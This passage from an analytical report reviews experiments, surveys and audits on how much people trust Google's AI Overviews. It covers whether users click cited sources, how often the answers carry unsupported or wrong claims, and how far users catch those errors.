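In August 2026, Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three colleagues published a separate field experiment with 1,100 participants, who used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026) summarises their paper in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate to outside websites by 8.8 percentage points.

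The 8.8-point difference seems to cover all searches, while the 19 points in Agarwal and Sen's experiment cover only searches with an AI Overview. In the April draft, 60% of all searches ended without a click in the normal group and 50% in the group with AI Overviews hidden, including searches where the extension had nothing to hide. If the 8.8 points do cover all searches, they are close to this 10-point difference.

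Wang and colleagues also had a group that used only AI Mode. Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that this group did so for one week. Their other treatment removed two features at once, so it can't show how much of the 8.8 points came from AI Overviews alone.

### How many of the lost visits were checks

AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, but people would not necessarily have used the lost visits to check information. When the extension hid the AI Overview, people had no AI answer to check. They could still have compared several websites, but the number of clicks suggests that most didn't. In this group, searches with at least one click averaged about 1.35 clicks, so at most about a third of them could have included the second click needed to compare two websites. The average was almost the same, 1.37, when AI Overviews were visible, but far fewer searches led to a click.

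A click can also mean something different once people have read an answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) makes this point about a very different setting, a news archive where researchers added AI answers with citations to the search function. Someone who opens an article there already has some of its information. On Google, too, people who click after reading an AI Overview may be more likely to be checking the answer than people who click from a results page without one.

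Even so, only 27% of searches with an AI Overview led to any outside click, so people opened a page to check the answer in at most 27% of these searches. Clicks on citation links are much rarer, at about 8% of all clicks according to Agarwal and Sen, and about 7% of outside clicks on searches with an AI Overview according to Radsch. That is roughly three citation clicks per 100 searches, compared with one per 100 visits in the Pew study. Some people will have clicked for other reasons, so even fewer opened a cited source to check a claim.

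## Whether trust comes from position, links or wording

Hiding AI Overviews makes people click more, but that doesn't explain why people believe them. A third view is that people trust an AI answer mainly because it reads well and has links, and that its position on the page matters less. If so, people should believe the same answer about as much halfway down the page as at the top.

A list of search results lets people see when sources disagree. For example, one snippet might give four days as the limit for keeping cooked rice, while the next gives one. An AI answer may confidently state only the four-day limit, so the reader never learns of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues describe this as a change from choosing among sources to reading a single answer "delivered in one voice".

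Links may add to the effect by suggesting that a claim has a source anyone could check, which may be enough to reassure people who never do. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, call this a "veneer of rigor". Aral and colleagues found citations in 92% of Google's AI answers in 2025, but in only 50% of those about Covid.

This view also fits two earlier findings that position alone doesn't explain. People learn to skip irrelevant ads even at the top of the page, and some participants in the eye-tracking study of AI Overviews gave the missing links as a reason for distrust.

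If people trust an AI answer because it has links, moving the answer down the page should hardly change their trust, removing the links should lower it, and bad links should raise it about as much as good ones, as long as few people open them. One large experiment has tested the first prediction, and another has tested the other two.

### Moving the summary down the page

In April 2025, Xu and colleagues (not the team that counted AI Overviews on trending searches) showed each of 2,004 US adults one imitation Google page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Participants then answered questions about the topic. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation.

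Every page had 12 search results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled as an AI Overview, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the search results and was told to mention only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summaries was therefore also in the results, where participants could find the other side of the argument.

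Participants then rated practices such as drinking raw milk on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers being more favorable.

| Summary | Arguing for benefits | Arguing for harms |
|---|---|---|
| At the top | 3.89 | 2.92 |
| In the middle | 3.74 | 3.17 |
| No summary | 3.43 | 3.43 |

Seeing a summary moved attitudes towards its side by about 0.4 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Harm summaries also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported. Benefit summaries had no clear effect on either. (The policies were restrictions, such as limits on raw milk sales, so the published scores make sense only if the researchers reversed the scale.)

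Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a smaller effect, of 0.10 standard deviations for benefit summaries and 0.17 for harm summaries. The two effects were statistically significant together, but only the effect for harm summaries was significant on its own. Position had no significant effect on people's intentions or policy support.

That may make position sound less important than it was. Compared with no summary, the average shift in the table is about 0.29 points for a summary in the middle and 0.49 for one at the top, so the middle position had about 60% of the effect of the top one. These are simple averages, and the estimate for position is fairly imprecise, but they don't support the idea that position hardly matters for persuasion.

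Among participants who had noticed and read the summary, its position made no detectable difference to how much they said they trusted it to give accurate information (p = 0.943, meaning that chance alone would almost always produce a gap at least as large). Position also didn't affect how useful people found the summary or whether they would turn such summaries off.

This is good evidence that the top position doesn't make an answer seem much more trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. About 600 people rated the summary in each position, so the true difference is probably no more than about an eighth of a standard deviation either way. The effect of position on attitudes was about that size.

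The trust ratings also leave out a quarter of the people who were shown a summary, because they didn't notice it or skipped it. Slightly more people gave a rating when the summary was at the top (78%, versus 73% in the middle). The groups had similar ages, politics and education, but people who notice a summary halfway down a page may be more careful readers, or more interested in AI.

### How a summary can persuade without seeming more trustworthy

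The trust question was about accuracy, and a one-sided summary can be accurate. Someone may correctly believe that a summary matches the search results on raw milk and allergies, yet come away with too favorable a view of raw milk because the summary left out *E. coli*. This could happen without any rise in trust if they gave the summary more weight than the results below it.

Suppose people form an attitude by averaging what they have read:

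attitude = w × S + (1 − w) × R

Here S is the attitude people would have after reading only the summary, R is the attitude they would have after reading only the results, and w is the weight they give the summary. If R is 3.4 and S is 5.4, a weight of 15% gives an attitude of 3.7 and a weight of 25% gives 3.9, close to the averages for benefit summaries in the middle and at the top, respectively. The value of S is made up, so the weights are only illustrative. Anchoring could raise w when people read the summary first, even if they would rate it equally accurate wherever it appeared.

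People who saw a summary may also have spent less time on the results. They stayed on the page for an average of 99 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for those who didn't see one. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared all five groups separately, although comparing everyone who saw a summary with everyone who didn't would probably show one. Reading 100 words takes about 25 seconds, so anyone who read the whole summary and stayed only 13 seconds longer must have spent less time on everything else.

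Another possibility is that people don't notice the influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a shopping experiment. (This team is different from the similarly named one that ran a field experiment on Google.) The experiment showed 278 US adults four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product three times: after reading the seller's description, after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and after seeing the other.

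A summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

Most of this effect came from negative summaries. According to the published model, a negative summary moved attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came first, and a positive one by about 0.3. This may be because people had just read a description written to sell the product, so their attitudes were already fairly positive and a positive summary couldn't improve them as much.

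After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They usually put the reviews first. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. If searchers are similar, asking them whether they trust AI answers would miss some of the answers' influence.

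However, a review can be helpful without being influential, such as when it confirms what someone already thinks and doesn't change their rating. Wang and colleagues also made everyone look at both sources in stages, which a search page doesn't do.

When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. This suggests that people who read the sources can recover from a misleading first impression. But the reviews in this experiment were full of personal detail, such as a shutter that jammed during a photo shoot, and a two-line search snippet may be much less persuasive.

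### Who the summaries persuaded

In the search experiment, Xu and colleagues found that benefit summaries clearly affected attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. Harm summaries affected attitudes regardless of how much people trusted AI. One explanation is that a warning seems worth heeding even from a doubtful source, since ignoring a true warning can be harmful.

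Benefit summaries also had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the topic. These people have the most to gain from checking sources and are probably the least able to tell from the text that something is missing. However, participants rated their trust in AI and their knowledge of the topic after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected both ratings.

The experiment didn't measure source checking, because the pages were static images that participants couldn't click. The results came from invented sites such as factcenter.com, so participants couldn't rely on familiar names either. They were looking at a page they had been given, not searching for an answer to their own question. Someone who wanted to know whether raw milk was safe for a child might read more carefully. Xu and colleagues mention a later study with clickable results, which was still under review when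 they wrote the paper.

### What links add

Li and Aral tested the effect of links in a study of 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024, shortly before AI Overviews became a standard part of Google in the United States. Each participant read nine answers from the experimental version, each on a separate page. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the other four were about inflation, vaccines, climate change and jobs replaced by AI.

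The text of each answer was the same for all six groups of participants, but its presentation differed. One group saw a plain AI answer without links. Another saw the text laid out like a featured snippet and learned that AI had not written it. The other four saw the AI answer with an added feature. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

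| Compared with a plain AI answer | Trust (points out of 7) | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +5.9 s |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | −2.5 s |
| With uncertain claims highlighted | −0.16 | −5.1 s |
| With other users' verdict on its helpfulness | +0.02 | −1.7 s |
| After an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | −1.3 s |

Links raised trust, as the third view predicts, but by only 0.09 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics (inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI), and it was larger among people without a college degree.

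The effect of links on trust is therefore no larger than the effect of position on attitudes in the other experiment. The two aren't directly comparable, since one experiment measured trust in an answer and the other measured attitudes toward raw milk. But the effect of links is too small to support the claim that links matter and position doesn't. Neither experiment varied both, so we don't know how their effects would compare on the same page.

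### Why bad links worked as well as good ones

In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one, which was usually broken but in two cases led to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers 0.02 points less than answers with good links, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A broken link looks exactly like a working one until someone clicks it, so this result mostly shows that too few people opened the bad link to affect the average rating. It doesn't show that people don't care whether sources are real. If one person in ten opened the link and then lowered their rating by half a point, the average would fall by 0.05 points, which is about the largest drop consistent with the data. People who did discover a bad link may well have lost trust in the answer.

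Some evidence suggests that links made people do more than glance at the page. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked about 0.3 more times than those with a plain AI answer. The click count is hard to interpret because it includes every click on the page, even those used to fill in the ratings. The plain-answer group also clicked more than the other groups without links, for no obvious reason. Participants with links clicked 0.7 to 0.9 more times per answer than those other groups.

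Even the higher figure doesn't show that people checked the claims. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, and the extra clicking declined over later answers. Li and Aral reasoned that people were most likely to notice a bad link in the first answer, but a bad link there had no clear effect on trust in that answer or in later ones.

The study also encouraged checking more than a Google search does, because the researchers had just asked people to judge whether the answers were accurate. People rarely click citation links outside studies, so if bad links went unnoticed here, they are even less likely to affect people's trust in everyday searches.

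### What happened when the answer showed its doubts

Highlighting had a larger effect than links. Participants in the highlighting group learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers added the colors by hand, using orange for claims with conflicting evidence online and green for claims with a valid source.

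Some answers were highlighted in both green and orange, and others only in orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colors, and highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall. If people saw the two versions about equally often, trust fell by about 0.33 points with orange alone and almost didn't change with both colors. That seems to conflict with Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. No version had only green, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a sign of confidence by itself.

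The drop in trust seems reasonable, since the orange claims were disputed. It is less reassuring that people who saw highlighting spent five seconds less on each answer than people who saw none, and that they spent less time on answers with only orange than on answers with both colors. They may have used the warning to decide which sentences to ignore, rather than which to look at more closely.

The researchers had removed the links from these answers, so people couldn't check a doubtful claim without leaving the survey. Highlighting might lead to more checking if an orange sentence had a source beside it.

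Trust was only weakly related to how long people spent on an answer. Across all the AI versions, people spent about one second less for each extra point of trust, out of an average of around 50 seconds. That difference is too small to suggest that people who trust an answer examine it much less, at least when they are paid to rate it.

### Wording is the least tested part

Neither of the two search experiments tested fluency. Li and Aral kept the text the same so that differences in trust could come only from its presentation. Xu and colleagues varied which side a summary took, but all their summaries had the same smooth style, with a short introduction and four headed points. People trusted benefit and harm summaries about equally and found the harm summaries slightly more useful.

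The comparison with ordinary search gives only indirect evidence about the text. When people believed that AI had not written an answer, they trusted it 0.04 points more. This difference did not hold up in a stricter test, in which the researchers repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups, though the effect of links did. Calling the text AI-written therefore made little difference to how believable people found it.

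The topic affected trust far more than the presentation did. Among people who saw plain AI answers, differences between the nine topics account for about 6% of the variation in trust ratings. Differences between the six groups account for less than 1%. People trusted the answer about climate change most and the one about gun control least, perhaps because of what they already believed about those subjects, or because one answer was better written. The data can't separate these two explanations.

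These experiments give no direct support to the plausible idea that smooth writing makes AI answers believable. To test it, researchers would have to keep the claims and links the same and change only the prose, for example by comparing a polished answer with a choppy one.

### What people say about AI summaries

In surveys, most people don't express much trust in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. Another 46% had little or no trust.

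More people found the summaries useful. A fifth called them extremely or very useful and 52% called them somewhat useful, for a total of 72%. Since 46% had little or no trust in the summaries, at least 18% of people must have found them useful despite this distrust. These people may use the summaries only as a starting point.

Pew Research Center found no difference in trust between Republicans and Democrats, whereas a year earlier Li and Aral had found that Republicans trusted AI answers more. In Pew's data, 63% of upper-income adults had at least some trust, compared with 50% of lower-income adults.

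In other surveys, people trusted AI less than ordinary search. About one in five Americans in a YouGov survey thought AI summaries were more trustworthy than traditional results, while 33% thought they were less trustworthy. A newer YouGov survey of 19 markets ranked the United States last, with 28% trusting AI search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (2026). Trust in ordinary search engines was more than 40 points higher. For news, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites an international survey in which 20% trusted what they found in AI answers and 32% what they found through search engines.

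The figures for trust in AI range from 20% to 53%, partly because the survey questions differ. Having "at least some" trust is a much weaker claim than trusting something outright, and some surveys covered chatbots as well as search summaries. None of these percentages measures how many people believe a given AI Overview.

AI answers usually appear at the top of the page, yet people say they trust them less than the links below. These comparisons are evidence against a simple version of the argument that trust comes from position. Either the top position adds little to stated trust, or people's doubts about AI outweigh what it adds.

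But those doubts seem to fade when people have an answer in front of them. A survey found a 40-point gap between search engines and AI. When Li and Aral showed people the same text under both descriptions, the gap was 0.04 on a seven-point scale. The questions and years were different, so the numbers can't be compared closely. Still, it seems that someone can distrust AI search in general and find nearly every individual answer believable. The general trust question in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment would not have measured this.

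People's accounts of their own habits also need to be read with caution. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't and 10% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. The figures come from a survey of 5,119 people in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Some of the 30% have probably read one without realising it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about a fifth of participants were wrong about whether the page they had just seen contained an AI summary.

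Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reports that 58% of US adults refer to AI summaries and that one in ten consult nothing else on the page. Most searches with an AI Overview still end without a click, so many people probably scroll down and read a few snippets without opening anything. Some may be comparing the snippets with the AI answer, but the survey doesn't show how many.

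## Whether people catch the answer when it is wrong

AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, and people would have used some of those visits to check the answer. Losing these checks leaves people worse informed only if some answers are wrong and readers now miss errors they would otherwise have found. Researchers have measured the error rate of AI Overviews several times, but they know far less about how often people notice the errors.

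### How often there is something to catch

Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, also carried out the largest audit of claims in AI Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the text into 98,020 single claims and compare each one with the pages its AI Overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model had been too lenient in the other two.

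| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports it | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
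| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. An average AI Overview makes about 13 claims, so one or two of them are unsupported. But about 42% of AI Overviews had no unsupported claims, while in nearly 3% most claims were unsupported.

An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, Coachella tickets may well be on sale at AXS even if no cited page says so. Weather answers did very badly in the audit, probably because Google takes live figures from a data feed and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The researchers also didn't read cited posts on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. If those posts supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims that match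 their sources may also be false, because the sources themselves can be wrong.

The contradicted claims are the clearest errors, and there was about one for every three AI Overviews in this audit. A reader could catch one by opening the right page, but the typical AI Overview cited eight pages.

Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews because about half of the trending queries were about sports.

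### Whether the answer itself is true

At the request of *The New York Times*, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report. Google switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 between the two tests.

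Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection seems fair, because few people search for facts as obscure as when Bob Marley's home became a museum. AI Overviews probably make fewer errors on everyday questions than the 9% measured on these obscure ones.

Oumi also tested whether the sources supported the answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that, of 1,609 AI Overviews from the Gemini 3 round, only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Another 52% were correct but made at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

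Oumi found a third of individual claims unsupported, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. This is probably because Oumi checked only the passage each citation link pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Someone who follows a link and reads only the highlighted passage would fail to confirm many claims that the rest of the page supports. Oumi also sells tools for building this kind of checking software, which gives it an interest in striking results.

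The most worrying change for source checking is the rise in correct answers that include an unsupported claim. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare in both rounds, these rose from 37% to 56% of all answers, while wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%. (The Miami Herald gives the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, which doesn't match Webb's breakdown.) The sample is small, but a rise of 19 points is more than chance would normally produce. AI Overviews seem to have become more accurate but harder to verify.

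Two newer audits were narrower. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested more than 2,100 AI responses on children's accounts and found inaccurate information, among other problems, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputes the report. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes Australian research on searches such as "15-minute cities".

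### Whether the cited sources are reliable

Researchers disagree about the quality of the sources AI answers cite. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers cited more low-credibility sites than ordinary search returned. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results.

Much of that gap comes from the lower part of the page. Half of the links on the first page led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the AI Overview's citations. The top three results alone scored slightly higher than the AI Overview's sources. People rarely look much further down, so for most readers the two sets of sources are probably about equally good.

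Nearly 30% of the cited sites were missing from the first page of search results, and these were slightly more credible than the rest. But whether a claim had support depended little on how good its sources were, so a reader who recognises a respected name on a citation card learns very little about whether the sentence next to it is supported.

AI Overviews also vary from one search to the next. Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice and found that the sources cited in AI Overviews changed more than the organic results did. The Miami Herald reports that two identical searches seconds apart can produce a right answer and a wrong one. Repeating a search might expose some errors, but someone who has just read a confidently worded answer has little reason to search again.

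### When two answers on the page disagree

Google sometimes shows an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same page. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions between the two. In April 2025 they ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, and 322 returned both. Three people compared the pairs and found about a third inconsistent.

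The two answers directly contradicted each other, such as safe and unsafe, in only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six pages. They gave different numbers in 18.7% of the pairs, and in more than half of the pairs for questions beginning with "when". Another 11.8% differed in subtler ways, such as how serious a risk was or whether an age limit applied.

A disagreement doesn't show which answer was wrong, and in some of the subtler cases the two answers covered different aspects of the question. But readers can see the disagreement without clicking, and it warns them that an answer may be wrong. Readers who skimmed would have seen even more disagreement. When the researchers compared only the sentences Google had highlighted, 41% of the pairs were inconsistent, presumably because the qualifications were often in the rest of the text.

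Google may already be holding back some of its worst answers. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that were in the page's code but hidden from users. Only 31% of these agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones.

### Which errors a check would catch

How easily readers can catch a wrong answer depends greatly on the kind of error, as the Miami Herald's examples show. One AI Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him. A reader could have caught the mistake by clicking the link.

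Another AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. It cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who opened all three might still not have known which year was right.

In a third case, checking the source would have made things worse. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about winning an invented hot-dog-eating contest for journalists. A day later, Google's AI Overview listed Germain as the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Anyone who opened the cited page would have found the same claim there.

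Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* describes an AI Overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, without mentioning that they might then get too few calories during treatment. A reader who checked a source could easily find the same advice and stop looking. Google later disabled AI Overviews for searches about liver tests, but it did so after an investigation by *The Guardian*, so we can infer little from this about whether ordinary users had noticed anything wrong.

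### What people did with a wrong answer

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, came closest to testing this directly. In spring 2023 they paid 90 people in the United States to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Each person saw five pairs of SUVs and had to pick the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine built on Bing. The others used a tool that wrote answers without links and was built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

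The researchers had picked a fifth pair of vehicles that GPT-3.5 often got wrong. It tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task required the figure with the seats folded down. This made the 4Runner look smaller than the other vehicle, though it has more cargo space.

| | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
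| Searches per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the first four pairs, people with the AI tool took half as long as people without it and did just as well (the difference between 92% and 95% could easily be chance). This is the benefit Google describes. On the fifth pair, people with the tool were about half as likely to choose correctly.

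Of the 51 people using the tool, 27 got the wrong figures from it. None of them caught the error, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24 (47%) chose correctly because the tool had given them correct figures. Among people who asked only one question, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the instructions, while those who got a right one had put the question in their own words.

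*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023 draft) points out that the cargo space shown to people with wrong figures was abnormally small for such a large vehicle, which was a clue to the error. None of the participants asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so people who saw a wrong answer don't seem to have suspected it was wrong.

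This result is worse than the one from Skitka's flight simulator, where students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Those students could see the correct gauge on the same screen, but these participants had only the answer. These participants also earned a flat $4 however well they chose, and hardly anyone in 2023 had much practice with such tools. Newer models make this kind of mistake less often, so people meet fewer errors, but that isn't evidence that people have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

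### What happened when the tool flagged its doubts

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people three pairs of vehicles to compare and a tool built on GPT-3, an even older model. They chose GPT-3 because it provided a probability for each piece of text it generated. One group saw measurements marked in red if their probability was 50% or lower. A second group also saw the more probable measurements marked in green, and a third saw plain text.

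On the last pair, where the first answer was usually wrong, only 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red marks alone and 58% with both colors. The improvement came mostly from people asking again. Among those who started by asking for the full comparison, highlighting led to more useful follow-up questions, especially when the answer was wrong. With plain text, 2 of 19 people asked one when the answer was right and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong.

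People checked much more with highlighting but trusted the tool about as much. On average, they rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5 with plain text and 3.8 and 4.0 with highlighting, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Highlighting had a less encouraging effect in Li and Aral's study, where people spent less time on answers with doubtful claims marked in orange. The results may differ because Li and Aral's participants had nothing to click, while those in the other study could ask another question.

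However, the vehicle experiment probably makes highlighting look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair, so a second question about that pair was very likely to produce the right answer. In ordinary use, a model can repeat its mistake or have high confidence in a false figure. Even under these favorable conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

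### Whether people open the references

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded what 12 undergraduates did with the references in mid-2025 versions of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students judged the accuracy of answers to questions such as why leaves change color in the fall.

The students hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system, and clicked on them even less often. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly. Since the students were supposed to be judging accuracy, people using chatbots in daily life may well check references even less often.

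The paper doesn't make clear whether the rates are shares of references or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked on 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which would be fairly diligent. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of the answers, they left about seven answers in eight unchecked. Ouyang and Narechania's conclusion that people rarely verify fits the second reading better. With only 12 students, one or two careful ones could have changed the rates noticeably. The students may also have known some of the answers already, and the study didn't measure how many errors they found.

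### What people said while they searched

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In the summer and fall of 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025, *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*) watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 look up health questions and explain what they were doing as they went. Each person researched whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, then a question of their own. They used Google first, then ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

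About a third of the participants commented on Google's AI Overviews. Five said they skipped the overviews, one because of the notorious advice to eat rocks. Most of those who read them had doubts, and nobody reported stopping at the overview. One person described reading it and then going through the results below because "I just don't know it enough to trust it".

This contrasts sharply with Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, in which 73% of searches with an AI Overview ended without an outside click. Some of the gap may be real. People probably take more care over their health than over an average search, AI Overviews were new and widely mocked in 2024, and a person can read the snippets without clicking. But participants in the health study had a researcher next to them asking whether they trusted what they saw. The researchers recruited them through loose personal connections. They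 also didn't record participants' screens, so the findings rest mainly on what people said.

About half of the participants said they were more willing to believe information they had seen or heard before. Comparing answers this way is a form of checking, but it works only if the answers come from different sources. Someone who reads the same claim in an AI Overview and in ChatGPT may be seeing two summaries of one web page.

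### From chatbots to results pages

Google users, like chatbot users, seem to make little use of references. They click on a citation in roughly three out of 100 searches with an AI Overview. Errors also seem hard to spot in both settings, because a fluent paragraph gives few hints about which of its sentences is wrong.

The finding that nobody caught the error is harder to apply to Google's AI Overviews. The GPT-3.5 tool showed people only one answer, while Google puts other results underneath. A snippet with a different figure might have led at least some of the 27 to notice the error. People also choose to open a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview appears whether they want it or not. Google's users therefore include people who distrust AI and would never have consulted it, and they may be quicker to look for another source. But some people don't realise that AI wrote the answer, so they have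 less reason to be cautious.

Chatbot users can ask a follow-up question, which is how the people who saw highlighting corrected themselves. On a results page, the closest equivalent is a new search, which may bring up another AI Overview based on some of the same sources.

### Whether people check more when a mistake matters

If skipping a check is usually a sensible way to save effort, people should check more when an error would do them more harm. In Wardle and colleagues' study, participants were more likely to say they would compare several sources when the health problem was more serious. Their own questions ranged from a dry scalp to the prognosis for breast cancer, but the researchers recorded intentions and didn't count how many sources people opened for each question.

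People's reports of their past behavior are less reassuring. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Giacometti and colleagues in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google for information about their pregnancy. More than 80% said that what they found online had at least a medium influence on their decisions, but only 42% had checked it with a doctor. Some of the others may have compared websites instead. The survey also covered online information in general, so it can't show how people treat AI Overviews.

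The AI Overviews themselves seldom prompted people to check. Only about 11% of those on pregnancy and baby care suggested talking to a health professional. Google prints a line below each AI Overview telling people to double-check, but because the line appears under every answer, it can't help them decide which answers need checking.

One reason people check health answers less may be that these answers are more reliable. In Xu and colleagues' audit, about 5% of health claims were unsupported, compared with 11% overall. But even if errors are half as likely, checking is more worthwhile when the possible harm is more than twice as great, as it often is with a medicine or a newborn. None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping the question and answer the same, so they can't show whether people respond to the stakes or only think they do.

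### Whether the links below the answer helped

The results under an AI Overview can contain what a reader needs to correct it. In the vehicle experiment, 93% of people using ordinary links got the fifth pair right, so the correct figures were on the web and most people could find them. On the pregnancy and baby care pages, about 104 of the 1,272 visible AI Overviews, or one in 12, appeared on the same page as a featured snippet that disagreed with them. That count leaves out any disagreement with the ordinary results. Hu and colleagues collected those pages automatically, so their data don't show whether readers would notice the disagreements.

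The Miami Herald describes one person who noticed a wrong answer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the AI Overview, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Directly below it was a *Daily Mail* headline about the mystery surrounding that death, and Punwasi saw the contradiction without opening a link.

Punwasi had an advantage, though, having just read something that the AI Overview contradicted, a news story saying that Hogan's wife might sue over the death. A parent who looks up how long baby acne lasts may have nothing to compare the answer with, and a wrong number of weeks will then look as plausible as the right one.

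## What publishers' traffic figures show about checking

If people open fewer sources because of AI answers, websites should get fewer visits from Google. News publishers have lost a large share of those visits since late 2024, and many blame AI Overviews. Their figures cover far more people than any experiment, but they include visits lost for any reason, and publishers can rarely tell whether a visitor came to check something.

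### What publishers have lost

Most of the industry-wide figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of websites. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) used this data to compare November 2025 with November 2024. Google Search sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide, and 38% fewer to the 797 American sites among them.

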